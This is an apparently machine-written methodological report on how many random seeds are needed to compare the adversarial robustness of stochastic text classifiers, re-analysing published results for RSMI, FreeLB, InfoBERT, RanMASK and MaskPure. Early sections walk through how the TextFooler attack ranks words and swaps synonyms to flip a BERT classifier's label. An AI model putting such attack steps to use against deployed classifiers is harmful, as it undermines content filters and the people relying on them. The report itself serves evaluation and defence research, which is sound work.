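# How many random seeds a robustness comparison between stochastic text classifiers needs

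## What a robustness score measures and why it changes between runs

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review or one of four topics for a news item. Most classifiers in robustness research start from a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT (2018), which researchers train further on labelled examples. Such a classifier can label more than nine in ten texts correctly and still fail when someone replaces a few words with synonyms, even though a human reader would give the altered text the same label. Rewording a text to cause such an error is an adversarial attack, and a robustness score measures how well a classifier withstands these attacks.

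Some defences randomly hide words, rewrite parts of the text or disturb the network's internal calculations, so that an attacker cannot tune the wording to one fixed target. These defences make the classifier stochastic, meaning that it draws random numbers when it predicts and can give the same text different labels. Its robustness score therefore changes between runs, where a run is one complete measurement of the score. A deterministic classifier's score also changes when someone retrains it. Comparing two defences requires distinguishing a real difference in robustness from this variation, and the number of runs determines how small a difference can be detected.

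### How a word-substitution attack works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that recurs throughout this literature. It assumes the attacker can submit texts and read the label and confidence scores, but cannot see inside the model. TextFooler deletes one word at a time, queries the classifier after each deletion, and ranks the words by how much their removal changes the scores. For example, a classifier might label the review "a dull and clumsy film" negative with a score of 0.97. If that score falls to 0.71 without "dull" and to 0.90 without "clumsy", the words have importance scores of 0.26 and 0.07, so "dull" ranks first. If deleting a word changes the label, its importance score is the drop in the old label's score plus the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler removes stop words such as "the" from the ranking.

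The algorithm then looks for substitutes for the top word. It collects up to 50 synonyms, the nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It puts each one into the sentence and uses a separate sentence encoder to discard versions whose meaning has drifted too far. It then queries the classifier with the remaining versions. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler returns the flipping version closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. In the example, "drab" might bring the score down to 0.62, after which "awkward" in place of "clumsy" takes it below one half and ends the search. If the algorithm reaches the end of the word list without flipping the label, the attack has failed on that text.

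Jin and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News, which contains short news items in four topics. On IMDb, which contains film reviews, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, and the attack changed about 6% of the words. The attack needed an average of 357 queries for a 43-word news item and 1,134 for a 215-word review.

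An attacker with enough queries and enough freedom to rewrite can break almost any classifier, so a robustness score depends on the limits set on the attack as much as on the attack itself. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, sets four limits: a minimum similarity in meaning, at most 50 synonyms per word, at most 30% of words changed on AG News and 10% on IMDb, and at most 50 queries per word of text.

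### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack has tried to change the label. Papers also call it after-attack accuracy or accuracy under attack. A text that the classifier got wrong before the attack counts as wrong. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attack manages to get misclassified. On a single set of texts, with clean accuracy C (the accuracy before the attack) and robust accuracy R, the two are linked:

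attack success rate = 1 − R/C

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank classifiers differently. Suppose two classifiers both have 40% robust accuracy, but one has 95% clean accuracy and the other has 80%. Their attack success rates are 58% and 50%, so the classifier with lower clean accuracy looks harder to attack.

For plain BERT on AG News, Li and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 19.1% and an attack success rate of 79.6%, both on 1,000 random texts. The 191 texts that survived are therefore 20.4% of those attacked, so the model classified about 936 texts correctly before the attack (own calculation). That is a clean accuracy of about 93.6%, compared with 94.5% on the whole test set, so the random choice of texts had already shifted accuracy by almost a percentage point.

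Both scores depend on the attack, its limits and the set of texts as well as on the classifier. Plain BERT on IMDb under TextFooler has a robust accuracy of 13.6% in Jin and colleagues' table and 10.3% in Li and colleagues', although the second team capped the share of changed words, which should weaken the attack. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) reports 5.9%. Each team used its own trained copy of BERT and its own sample of 1,000 texts. With only one number from each team, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the settings and how much from chance.

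### Where the random draws come in

Masking replaces randomly chosen words with a blank marker, which may remove an attacker's substitute before the text reaches the classifier. A defence can stop there or refill the blanks with a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words from their context. The words it fills in depend on which words were randomly masked. BAE, one of the four attacks in *RTD-Guard* (2026), also uses a masked language model, to generate candidate replacement words.

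A neural network turns a text into a label through a series of hidden layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Moon and colleagues add Gaussian noise, which is fresh random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to those lists every time a text passes through. A wider bell curve makes the classifier harder to attack but may reduce its accuracy.

Because a single draw is unreliable, these systems usually process many randomised copies of a text and combine the answers, as RanMASK and MaskPure do with masked copies. The number of copies is called the vote count. Li and colleagues averaged the classifier's raw scores over 100 copies for AG News and 16 for IMDb. A higher vote count makes the answer more stable but multiplies the computation needed for every query.

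A robustness score fluctuates for four separate reasons, and randomness at prediction time is only one of them.

Training is the only source of randomness that affects every classifier. The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training, including the starting weights of the new layers and the order of the training examples. A different seed produces a different model, and testing the first model repeatedly cannot show how the second would have scored.

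A stochastic classifier also varies at prediction time, because the inference seed fixes which words the system masks or which noise it adds. The attack loop can magnify this randomness, because TextFooler stops at the first wrong answer. Suppose that each substitution query had an independent 1% chance of a wrong answer from this randomness alone. Over 300 queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer would be 95% (own calculation). The text then counts as broken if the evaluator accepts that one answer, but may not if the evaluator submits the final wording again.

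The attack's search can also be random. TextFooler has no random step, so it takes the same path every time against a deterministic classifier. Against a stochastic one, its path varies because it ranks words by importance using noisy scores. Other attacks make random choices themselves. GAversary, from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), breeds a population of altered texts over several generations, picking the words to replace at random and mixing pairs of altered texts by coin flip. On film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. That 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the search. On AG News with BERT, the gap was smaller, with accuracy at 73.2% under GAversary and 81.6% under BAE. The paper reports only one value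 for each attack, so readers can't compare this gap with the variation between runs.

The last source of variation is the choice of test texts. AG News has 7,600 test texts and IMDb has 25,000, but evaluators commonly draw 1,000 because attacks are slow. Two teams that draw separately will get different scores for the same model. Running both classifiers on the same texts removes much of this variation from a comparison, but not the variation from training seeds.

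### Why a fixed seed does not settle the matter

Fixing every seed usually makes a result repeatable, but hardware can still cause small differences between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order varies between runs. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can flip the label of a text right at the boundary between two labels. They can also change which substitute is chosen early in an attack, which changes every later query. During training, they carry through thousands of successive updates, so the same seed can produce two slightly different models.

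In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent each unchanged request eight times to Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses among given options instead of writing text. Jev sometimes gave different decisions for identical requests. They counted a request as failed if any of the eight answers was wrong. In all 16 groups of data, this failure rate was lower than the raw success rate of their combined attacks, so the attacks did more than chance alone. However, some of the "successes" in a raw attack score could have occurred without an attack. Repeated requests cannot identify the cause of the variation, and rounding on the hardware is only one candidate.

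*Evasion Attacks* (2026), which tests a compact BERT variant on spam messages, fixes its random seeds and lists its settings so that others can reproduce its figures. This is good practice, but rerunning the code only repeats the same single draw, so it doesn't show how the score would change with other seeds.

### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose a team measures robust accuracy n times and gets the values z₁ to zₙ, with mean z̄. The standard deviation across runs is

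s = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / (n − 1) ]

and it describes how far a single run typically lies from the mean. The standard error of the mean is s/√n. It describes how far the mean itself may lie from the value that endless runs would give. More runs make the standard error shrink, while the standard deviation merely becomes better known.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports the standard deviation s and a 95% interval of z̄ ± t·s/√n for a detector trained with four seeds. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from few runs. With four runs, t is 3.18, so the interval extends 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean (own calculation). Readers who assume the usual "two standard errors" would think the result is more precise than it is.

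Papers often print "±" without saying what quantity it shows. With five runs, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error, so mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation can make an unconvincing gap seem convincing.

### The binomial standard error as a ceiling

A score that counts right and wrong answers on N texts unavoidably fluctuates, and the largest possible size of that fluctuation can be calculated. For a fixed set of texts and a fixed trained model, let qᵢ be the probability that text i is classified correctly after the attack, taken over all the random draws at prediction time and in the attack. A text that is always classified correctly has qᵢ = 1, one that is always misclassified has qᵢ = 0, and one near the decision boundary has a value in between. The expected score a is the average of the qᵢ.

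The outcome for text i is 1 or 0, with variance qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). If the outcomes are independent of each other, their variances add, and dividing the sum of outcomes by N divides the variance by N²:

variance of the score = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / N²

Writing each qᵢ as a plus its deviation from a turns the sum into

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = N·a(1 − a) − Σ(qᵢ − a)²

The last term is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the variance is at most a(1 − a)/N. The variance equals this bound only when every text has the same probability of surviving. The square root of the bound is the binomial standard error.

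| Number of texts | a = 50% | a = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

The standard deviation of a real classifier's score should be well below the ceiling, because many texts always survive or always fail, whatever the random draw. If 400 of 1,000 texts always survive, 400 never do, and 200 survive half the time, the expected score is 50% and the standard deviation is 0.7 points, less than half the ceiling of 1.6. If each run also draws fresh texts from a large pool, the subtracted term disappears and the standard deviation equals the full binomial standard error.

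If the standard deviation across runs is far above this ceiling, the outcomes cannot have been independent, and many texts must have changed outcome together. This usually happens because some training seeds produce more robust classifiers than others. Adding test texts does not remove this variation, so estimating the average score precisely requires more training runs. For example, if retraining alone gives the expected score a standard deviation of 3 points, then at a score of 50% the total standard deviation is 3.4 points on 1,000 texts and still 3.0 on 10,000 (own calculation).

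*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text with five different seeds and reports a mean balanced accuracy of 92.20% on 53,738 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. The paper treats this spread, which is small in absolute terms, as a sign of stability. But if single texts flipped independently between runs, the standard deviation of plain accuracy would be at most 0.12 points, about a sixth of the observed spread (own calculation). Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on human and machine texts, which raises this ceiling when one class is rare. The ceiling would reach 0.75 points only if the rarer class had fewer than about 600 texts, so unless the classes were that unbalanced, the five seeds produced detectors of measurably different quality.

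A spread below the ceiling does not prove that the models are equally robust, since the independent part may be much smaller than the ceiling and real differences between models may account for the rest. A standard deviation from three or five runs is also rough, so a value 1.3 times the ceiling is inconclusive. To find out how much each source contributes, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the others fixed.

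### What current text-defence benchmarks report

The attacks have changed little. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text, lists TextFooler and BAE among the standard baselines. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) evaluates its method with TextFooler and two other attacks at the default settings of TextAttack, a shared software library, and *RTD-Guard* takes its four attacks from the same library. Using the same code removes one reason for scores to differ between papers.

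In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) aim to extend the benchmark of Li and colleagues. They cover six datasets, from film reviews to commonsense questions, and compare seven published defences with their new one, TTSO++. All these defences act during training, for instance by disturbing word vectors or discouraging overconfident answers, so the benchmark includes no stochastic classifier and only the training seed can change the model. The tables give one value per cell, with no spread and no repeated training runs.

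Wang and Lin argue for attacking the entire test set instead of a sample. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, this means attacking 1,821 texts. This lowers the maximum binomial standard error, which occurs at a score of 50%, from 1.6 to 1.2 points (own calculation), but does not change the variation from training.

How much that matters depends on the claim. On SST-2 with BERT, under TextFooler, the best of the older defences has 15.5% robust accuracy, while TTSO, a 2024 method that softens the model's confidence during training, has 41.6%. Variation between training seeds would have to be extreme to produce a gap of 26 points. TTSO++ improves on TTSO by an average of 1.6 points over 24 comparisons on four datasets, three models and two attacks (own calculation). In one comparison, on a paraphrase dataset, the lead is 0.2 points, or about four of 1,725 test items. Most of these gaps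 would prove little alone, but TTSO++ leads in all 24 comparisons. That would be unlikely by chance, even though the comparisons use only twelve pairs of trained models, each tested under both attacks. So there is decent evidence that TTSO++ helps, but very little about how much it helps on any given dataset.

Lan and colleagues publish a rerun baseline beside their attack scores, which is unusual, and they mention another 2026 benchmark, JevAdvBench, that also measures variation between identical requests. Their main comparison of 30 models uses only 141 reworded inputs. At an attack success rate of 50%, the binomial standard error on 141 inputs is 4.2 points (own calculation). The error is larger for any model that misclassified some of the original texts, because the success rate excludes those texts.

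## RSMI: three training runs of a classifier with noise layers and masking

RSMI (randomized smoothing with masked inference) is a stochastic classifier, yet its robustness score varied less across three training runs than the scores of two deterministic defences. Moon and colleagues, who developed RSMI, published the mean, highest and lowest score for each set of three runs. Readers can use these to calculate the score of every run and check how much the main comparison depends on chance.

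*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later reran RSMI with five seeds and a more restricted TextFooler attack. On IMDb with BERT, RSMI's average robust accuracy was 60.0%, rising to 80.9% with an added layer trained to remove noise from the network's last hidden layer. On AG News, RSMI scored 52.6%, compared with 63.2% in the original paper, although the limits on the attack should have raised the score.

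### How RSMI classifies a text

The first component of RSMI is Gaussian noise in the hidden layers. For film reviews, Moon and colleagues used four noise layers with a standard deviation of 0.3 on BERT, and three with a standard deviation of 0.4 on RoBERTa, a 2019 model with BERT's design and longer pretraining. Averaging over the noise makes the classifier's output change more gradually as the word vectors change. Moon and colleagues use this to prove that the label stays the same within a certain distance of the original vectors. A synonym's vector can lie outside that distance, so the proof does not guarantee resistance to word substitution, and the evidence for that resistance comes from attack tests.

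RSMI's second component masks the words that matter most to the prediction. It first classifies the text, then calculates how much a small change in each word's vector would change the error for the predicted label. Words with the largest effect rank highest, because an attacker is likely to have tampered with them. In "a drab and clumsy film", these might be "drab" and "clumsy". RSMI replaces the top few words (for film reviews, three on BERT and four on RoBERTa) with a blank marker and classifies what remains. Moon and colleagues preferred this to purely random masking, whose apparent robustness mostly disappeared as they combined more masked copies.

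RSMI then takes a first vote by classifying the same masked text five times, with new noise each time. If a binomial test finds that the majority is larger than coin flips would produce, RSMI returns the majority label. Otherwise it takes a second vote over 50 new copies, choosing the masked words at random from a longer list of high-ranking words, so that the copies differ in their masks as well as their noise. Altered texts are expected to produce disagreement more often than clean ones, so RSMI can reserve the second vote, which takes more computation, for suspicious cases.

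In the printed algorithm, RSMI accepts the first vote if the test's p-value exceeds 0.98, which reverses the usual rule. Moon and colleagues do not specify which tail of the distribution they use. With two labels and five predictions, an upper-tail test gives a p-value of at most 0.5, so RSMI would never accept the first vote. A lower-tail test gives 1.0 for a unanimous vote and 0.97 for four against one, so RSMI would accept only a unanimous vote (own calculation).

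For the attack tests, Moon and colleagues replaced the label count in the second vote with an average of the 50 copies' raw scores. They did this because a label count hides the small changes in confidence that guide TextFooler, which would make RSMI look more robust than it is.

Repeating such tests takes a long time. On film reviews with RoBERTa, TextFooler needed an average of 1,917 queries per text against RSMI and 588 against the undefended model. RSMI also took 3.5 times as long per prediction as the undefended model on a question-answering dataset. If that factor holds for film reviews, attacking RSMI takes about eleven times as long as attacking the undefended model (own calculation).

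### FreeLB and InfoBERT, the deterministic baselines

Both baselines in the stability test act only during training. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) starts from a small random disturbance of the word vectors and adjusts it over several steps to increase the classifier's error. At each step it also records how the network's weights should change to reduce the error, and it updates the weights once with the average. The method was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to stop attackers.

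*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the training objective, both based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term limits how much information each word's internal representation keeps about that word, to remove detail that an attacker could exploit. The second increases the information shared between the representation of the whole sentence and those of words that are informative but not too easy to disturb. InfoBERT can be added to FreeLB's training procedure.

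Wang and colleagues report single scores with no measure of spread. Zhu and colleagues trained five times per task and report medians, warning that training "can be very unstable" even without an adversarial method. In two of their comparisons, one of the five runs of a rival method failed to converge.

### Three training runs on film reviews

Moon and colleagues trained each defence three times from different random starting points and attacked each model with TextFooler. By their general rule, each attack used 1,000 randomly drawn texts. The table shows robust accuracy on IMDb in per cent. All values come from their paper except the middle run and the binomial standard error, which were calculated for this report. The middle run was found by subtracting the highest and lowest runs from three times the mean. In all six rows, the standard deviation recalculated from the three runs matches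 the published one.

| Model and defence | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run | Mean ± standard deviation | Binomial standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, RSMI | 69.50 | 70.10 | 73.40 | 71.00 ± 2.10 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB | 0.23 | 10.10 | 17.30 | 9.21 ± 8.57 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, InfoBERT | 3.17 | 4.83 | 7.60 | 5.20 ± 2.24 | 0.7 |
| BERT, RSMI | 54.77 | 55.90 | 56.40 | 55.69 ± 0.84 | 1.6 |
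| BERT, FreeLB | 0.47 | 1.30 | 10.50 | 4.09 ± 5.57 | 0.6 |
| BERT, InfoBERT | 0.53 | 9.01 | 26.40 | 11.98 ± 13.19 | 1.0 |

Moon and colleagues attribute the last InfoBERT figure (13.19) and the matching RSMI figure (0.84) to AG News in their text, but to IMDb in their table. The table is almost certainly right, because the highest runs in those two rows, 26.40 and 56.40, equal the IMDb scores in the paper's main results. The AG News scores there are 19.90 and 63.20.

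Clean accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.67 points in all six cases. In the clearest example, the three FreeLB models on BERT had nearly equal clean accuracy (92.36% to 92.53%), but their robust accuracy ranged from 0.47% to 10.50%.

For FreeLB on RoBERTa, the measured standard deviation is more than nine times the binomial standard error of 0.9 points. When TextFooler attacks a deterministic classifier, the only substantial sources of variation are training and the choice of test texts. Even if each run used new texts, their choice would account for about 1% of the variance (own calculation), so nearly all the rest must come from training.

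RSMI's standard deviation on RoBERTa is 1.46 times the binomial standard error, which may be chance with only three runs. If scores are normally distributed, three runs produce a standard deviation at least r times the true one with probability e^(−r²). For r = 1.46, this is 12%, so independent noise in single texts could explain the whole spread (own calculation). InfoBERT's standard deviation on RoBERTa is almost the same in points, but its r is 3.2 and the probability is below 1 in 10,000. Its r is higher because independent text-level noise produces a much smaller standard deviation at InfoBERT's score near 5% than at RSMI's near 70%.

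In a separate experiment, Moon and colleagues resubmitted altered texts that had fooled RSMI, 1,000 times each. RSMI classified most of them correctly in every round, which confirms that the outcome for a single text can change with RSMI's random draws. The attack had often succeeded because of one particular random draw, so a second attack on the same model could succeed on a somewhat different set of texts. Moon and colleagues did not report robust accuracy from repeated attacks on one trained model, so the share of RSMI's spread that comes from training is unknown.

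The number of texts is also uncertain. A score on exactly 1,000 texts must be a multiple of 0.1 points, but the scores of five of the six lowest runs are not. All five fit multiples of one thirtieth of a point, which could result from using 3,000 texts or averaging over three attacks (own calculation). A larger sample would lower the binomial standard error and strengthen the case that training causes the baselines' spread. All three RSMI scores on RoBERTa are consistent with 1,000 texts.

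RSMI was the steadiest of the three defences on both models, but the evidence is weaker on RoBERTa, where it hardly differed from InfoBERT (2.10 against 2.24 points). With three runs per defence, the standard F-test finds a significant difference at the 5% level only if the larger variance is at least 39 times the smaller. On BERT, the two baselines' variances were about 44 and 250 times RSMI's, but on RoBERTa neither ratio reached 39, and FreeLB's was 17 (own calculation). The test also assumes normally distributed scores, which is doubtful for scores near their lower limit of zero. Moon and colleagues did not publish the spread of their two other baselines, one of which trains on attacked texts and beat InfoBERT on both models. The result therefore does not show that stochastic classifiers are generally steadier than deterministic ones.

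Results can also vary widely between training runs without an attack. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten training runs of RoBERTa on each of several datasets of persuasive text, with fixed data splits. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points, while recall, the share of positive examples that the classifier finds, varied by 25.6. In one run, the classifier found no positive examples. An experiment with only a few runs can easily miss such a failure, or include one and make the method look worse than it is.

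### The headline scores are the best of three runs

Moon and colleagues' main results table gives one robust accuracy for each combination of defence, model and attack. For TextFooler on IMDb, each of the six values for RSMI, FreeLB and InfoBERT matches the highest of the three corresponding runs in the stability table. If they had picked one run at random in each case, the chance of picking the highest all six times would be 1 in 729 (own calculation). They state that they ran the baselines three times to obtain "the best performance of the baselines". The matching figures show that they also reported the best run for RSMI.

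Treating every method alike sounds fair, but reporting the maximum favours methods with a large spread. The expected size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. For any three numbers, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances. If the numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each pairwise difference is normal with standard deviation σ√2, and its average size is 2σ/√π. So

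expected range = ½ · 3 · 2σ/√π = 3σ/√π

A normal distribution is symmetric, so the highest draw lies half the range above the mean on average:

expected inflation = 3σ/(2√π) ≈ 0.85σ

The corresponding factor is 0.56 for the best of two runs, 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. Suppose two defences have the same true mean, but one has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other of 10. Reporting the best of three runs would put the more variable defence ahead by 6.8 points on average.

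In Moon and colleagues' data, the highest run exceeds the mean by 0.7 points for RSMI on BERT and by 14.4 points for InfoBERT on BERT. The excess is between 0.85 and 1.15 measured standard deviations, somewhat above the theoretical average, partly because the standard deviation from three runs tends to be too low and partly because scores near zero have more room to rise than to fall.

Comparing maxima instead of means made RSMI's lead look smaller. RSMI leads FreeLB on RoBERTa by 56.1 points in maxima and 61.8 in means, and it leads InfoBERT on BERT by 30.0 points in maxima and 43.7 in means.

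A best-of-three score can still be useful to someone who plans to train three models and keep the most robust one. It is better to choose the model on one set of attacked texts and measure it on another, because some of the winner's advantage may be luck with the texts. For FreeLB this would change little, because almost all of the spread in its scores is between models, so the model that scored 17.3% would probably score about that again. But 17.3% is the score of one good model, and someone who trains FreeLB once should expect something closer to 9%, with a real risk of scoring almost zero.

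### Testing two of the gaps

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that the methods have the same spread, which makes it suitable here. For three runs of each method, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, let A = s₁²/3 and B = s₂²/3. Then

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(A + B)

degrees of freedom = 2(A + B)² / (A² + B²)

The degrees of freedom determine how large t must be. Here they lie between 2 and 4, and they are close to 2 if one method is much noisier than the other, because the uncertainty estimate then depends almost entirely on the noisier method's three runs.

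For RSMI and FreeLB on RoBERTa, the means differ by 61.8 points. A is 1.5 and B is 24.5, so the standard error of the difference is 5.1 points and t is 12.1. This is well above the 5% threshold, which is about 3.9 with 2.2 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the true lead is about 42 to 82 points (own calculation). RSMI is therefore far more robust than FreeLB under this attack, but with three runs the size of its lead is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

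In the main results on BERT, InfoBERT leads FreeLB by 26.4% to 10.5%, a gap of 15.9 points, but the means over the three training runs are only 7.9 points apart. With A = 58.0 and B = 10.3, the standard error is 8.3 points and t is 0.95, where about 3.4 would be needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from about −20 to +36 points (own calculation). The data are therefore consistent with a large lead for either method or no difference, and only more training runs could narrow the interval.

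| Comparison | Gap between best runs | Gap between means | t | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSMI over FreeLB, RoBERTa | 56.1 | 61.8 | 12.1 | RSMI ahead |
| InfoBERT over FreeLB, BERT | 15.9 | 7.9 | 0.95 | unresolved |

The t-test also assumes roughly normal scores, which three runs cannot confirm. A rank test avoids this assumption because it uses only the order of the scores. But six scores can split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10 even when the groups don't overlap. The case for RSMI therefore depends on the size of the gap. On RoBERTa, its worst run scored 52 points above FreeLB's best.

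Other measurements also suggest that the order of the two baselines is uncertain. Moon and colleagues' results on RoBERTa reverse it, with FreeLB ahead by 4.0 points on average and a t statistic of 0.8. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, FreeLB has 29.4% robust accuracy on IMDb with BERT under TextFooler, and InfoBERT has 19.2%. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 28.9% for FreeLB and 25.3% for InfoBERT on the same dataset and attack. The 2021 benchmark limits the attack, which may explain part of its higher scores and could affect the two methods differently. The 2021 and 2023 papers each give only one score per method, so neither can show whether the order would stay the same after retraining.

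The same doubt applies to FreeLB's lead over no defence. Under TextFooler, Wang and Lin measured 10.3% for FreeLB and 8.6% for the undefended model on SST-2, but 8.6% and 9.9% on MR, another set of film-review sentences. If FreeLB's scores vary as much on these datasets as they did on IMDb, gaps of one or two points carry almost no information. Error bars may not capture this variation. *AdaptDel* (2025), which still uses FreeLB as a baseline, gives 95% bootstrap intervals for its robust accuracies. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling existing results. If it resamples only one trained model's results on the test texts, its interval omits the variation between training runs, which accounted for nearly all of FreeLB's variation on IMDb.

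## RanMASK and MaskPure: voting over randomly masked copies

RSMI's three training runs could not separate the effect of retraining from the effect of random draws at prediction time. For defences that vote over randomly masked copies of a text, a short calculation gives the size of the prediction-time effect, because the copies are independent draws. The published tables for two such defences, RanMASK and MaskPure, also happen to contain repeated measurements.

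### From masking words to refilling them

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which classifies many randomly masked copies of a text and returns the label with the most votes. The classifier trains on texts with the same share of masked words, so it learns to classify text with words missing.

On AG News, Zeng and colleagues masked 90% of the words, so each word an attacker substitutes is hidden in about nine copies in ten. A typical 43-word news item has only four visible words in each copy, yet the vote still labelled 91.1% of unaltered items correctly. The film-review sentences in SST-2 tolerate much less masking, because their sentiment may depend on one or two words. At 90% masking, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing, and Zeng and colleagues chose 30% for this dataset.

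Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, mask random words, insert extra blanks at random positions, and use BERT to predict a word for each blank before they classify the text. They repeat this ten times and average the classifier's scores over the ten rewritten texts. The same network fills the blanks and classifies the result, and its training includes perturbed word vectors of the kind used in FreeLB. Refilling rarely restores the original wording. In one printed example, a reviewer kept running out of "space on powerboards", and the refilled text says "working out of bed on powerboards", but the classifier still gives the correct label with a score of about 80%.

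MaskPure (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses separate networks to fill in masked words and to classify the text. It makes 11 copies of a text, masks 30% of the words in each, and refills them with a BERT model further trained on similar texts. A ready-made BERT classifier, with no adversarial training, then labels the copies. Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the results: averaging the confidence scores, scoring each label by its share of the votes, and giving the winning label a score of one and all others zero.

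### How a vote changes the noise on one text

Let p be the probability that one randomly masked copy of a text gets the correct label. With two possible labels and an odd number of votes n, the probability that the majority is correct is

q = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. If p is 0.6, 11 votes give the correct label about 75% of the time. Two runs disagree on the text when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2q(1 − q), or 37%. With 101 votes, the majority is right about 98% of the time and two runs disagree only 4% of the time.

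| p for one copy | 11 votes: correct | 11 votes: two runs disagree | 101 votes: correct | 101 votes: two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 63% | 46% | 84% | 26% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 37% | 98% | 4% |
| 0.70 | 92% | 14% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 98.8% | 2.3% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | over 99.9% | 0.06% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

AG News has four labels, so the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes, and q is then somewhat higher than in the table.

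A text adds q(1 − q) to the variance of the number of correct answers, so texts near p = 0.5 produce nearly all the noise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 texts have p = 0.9 and the other 100 have p = 0.6. With 11 votes, the borderline texts account for about 99% of the prediction-time variance, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.43 points. With 101 votes, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points (own calculation).

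Real test sets also contain texts with p much closer to 0.5, and extra votes settle their predictions slowly. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 over 1,000 texts, going from 11 to 101 votes would reduce the standard deviation only from about 0.9 to 0.5 points. With n votes, the width of the band of undecided texts is proportional to 1/√n. The variance shrinks at the same rate, and the standard deviation is its square root, so halving the standard deviation takes about 16 times as many votes (own calculation).

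An attack creates borderline texts because it keeps changing words until the vote flips. The number of votes also affects the risk that one unlucky answer lets the attack succeed. If an altered text has p = 0.8, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 queries is 69% with 11 votes and practically zero with 101 (own calculation). A text that adds almost no noise to clean accuracy can therefore add a lot of noise to robust accuracy.

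Voting cannot average out the variation from retraining, because a new training seed changes p itself. If one trained model has p = 0.4 on a text and another has p = 0.6, they give different answers 63% of the time with 11 votes and 96% of the time with 101 (own calculation). More votes make each model's own answer more consistent, so the two models disagree more often.

### The RanMASK certificate

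Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no choice of substitutes can change the label. Take a text x of h words, of which k stay visible in each copy, and let x′ be the same text after an attacker has changed at most d words. Let p_c(x) be the probability that a randomly masked copy of x gets label c. Then

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ, where Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Δ is the probability that at least one of the d words the attacker changes stays visible in a masked copy. β is the probability that a masked copy of the original text gets label c, given that at least one of the positions the attacker will change is visible.

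The proof divides the masks into two groups. If a mask hides every changed word, the masked copies of x and x′ are identical, so this group contributes equally to p_c(x) and p_c(x′) and cancels in the subtraction. The remaining masks contribute βΔ to p_c(x) and at least zero to p_c(x′), so the difference cannot exceed βΔ. If c is the correct label and p_c(x) − βΔ is above 0.5, then c must also win the vote on x′. MaskPure's proof follows the same steps but requires a refilling model that always fills identical masked texts with the same words.

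For a 43-word news item with four visible words and five changed ones, Δ is 0.40. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p_c(x), so p_c(x) must be above 0.84 (own calculation).

Calculating p_c(x) exactly is usually impractical. A 43-word text with 13 masked words has about 37 billion possible masks. Zeng and colleagues instead classify 5,000 random copies and use the Clopper–Pearson method to find a lower bound. If n_c of n copies get label c, the bound is the value of p at which n_c or more such results would have probability α:

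lower bound = B(α; n_c, n − n_c + 1)

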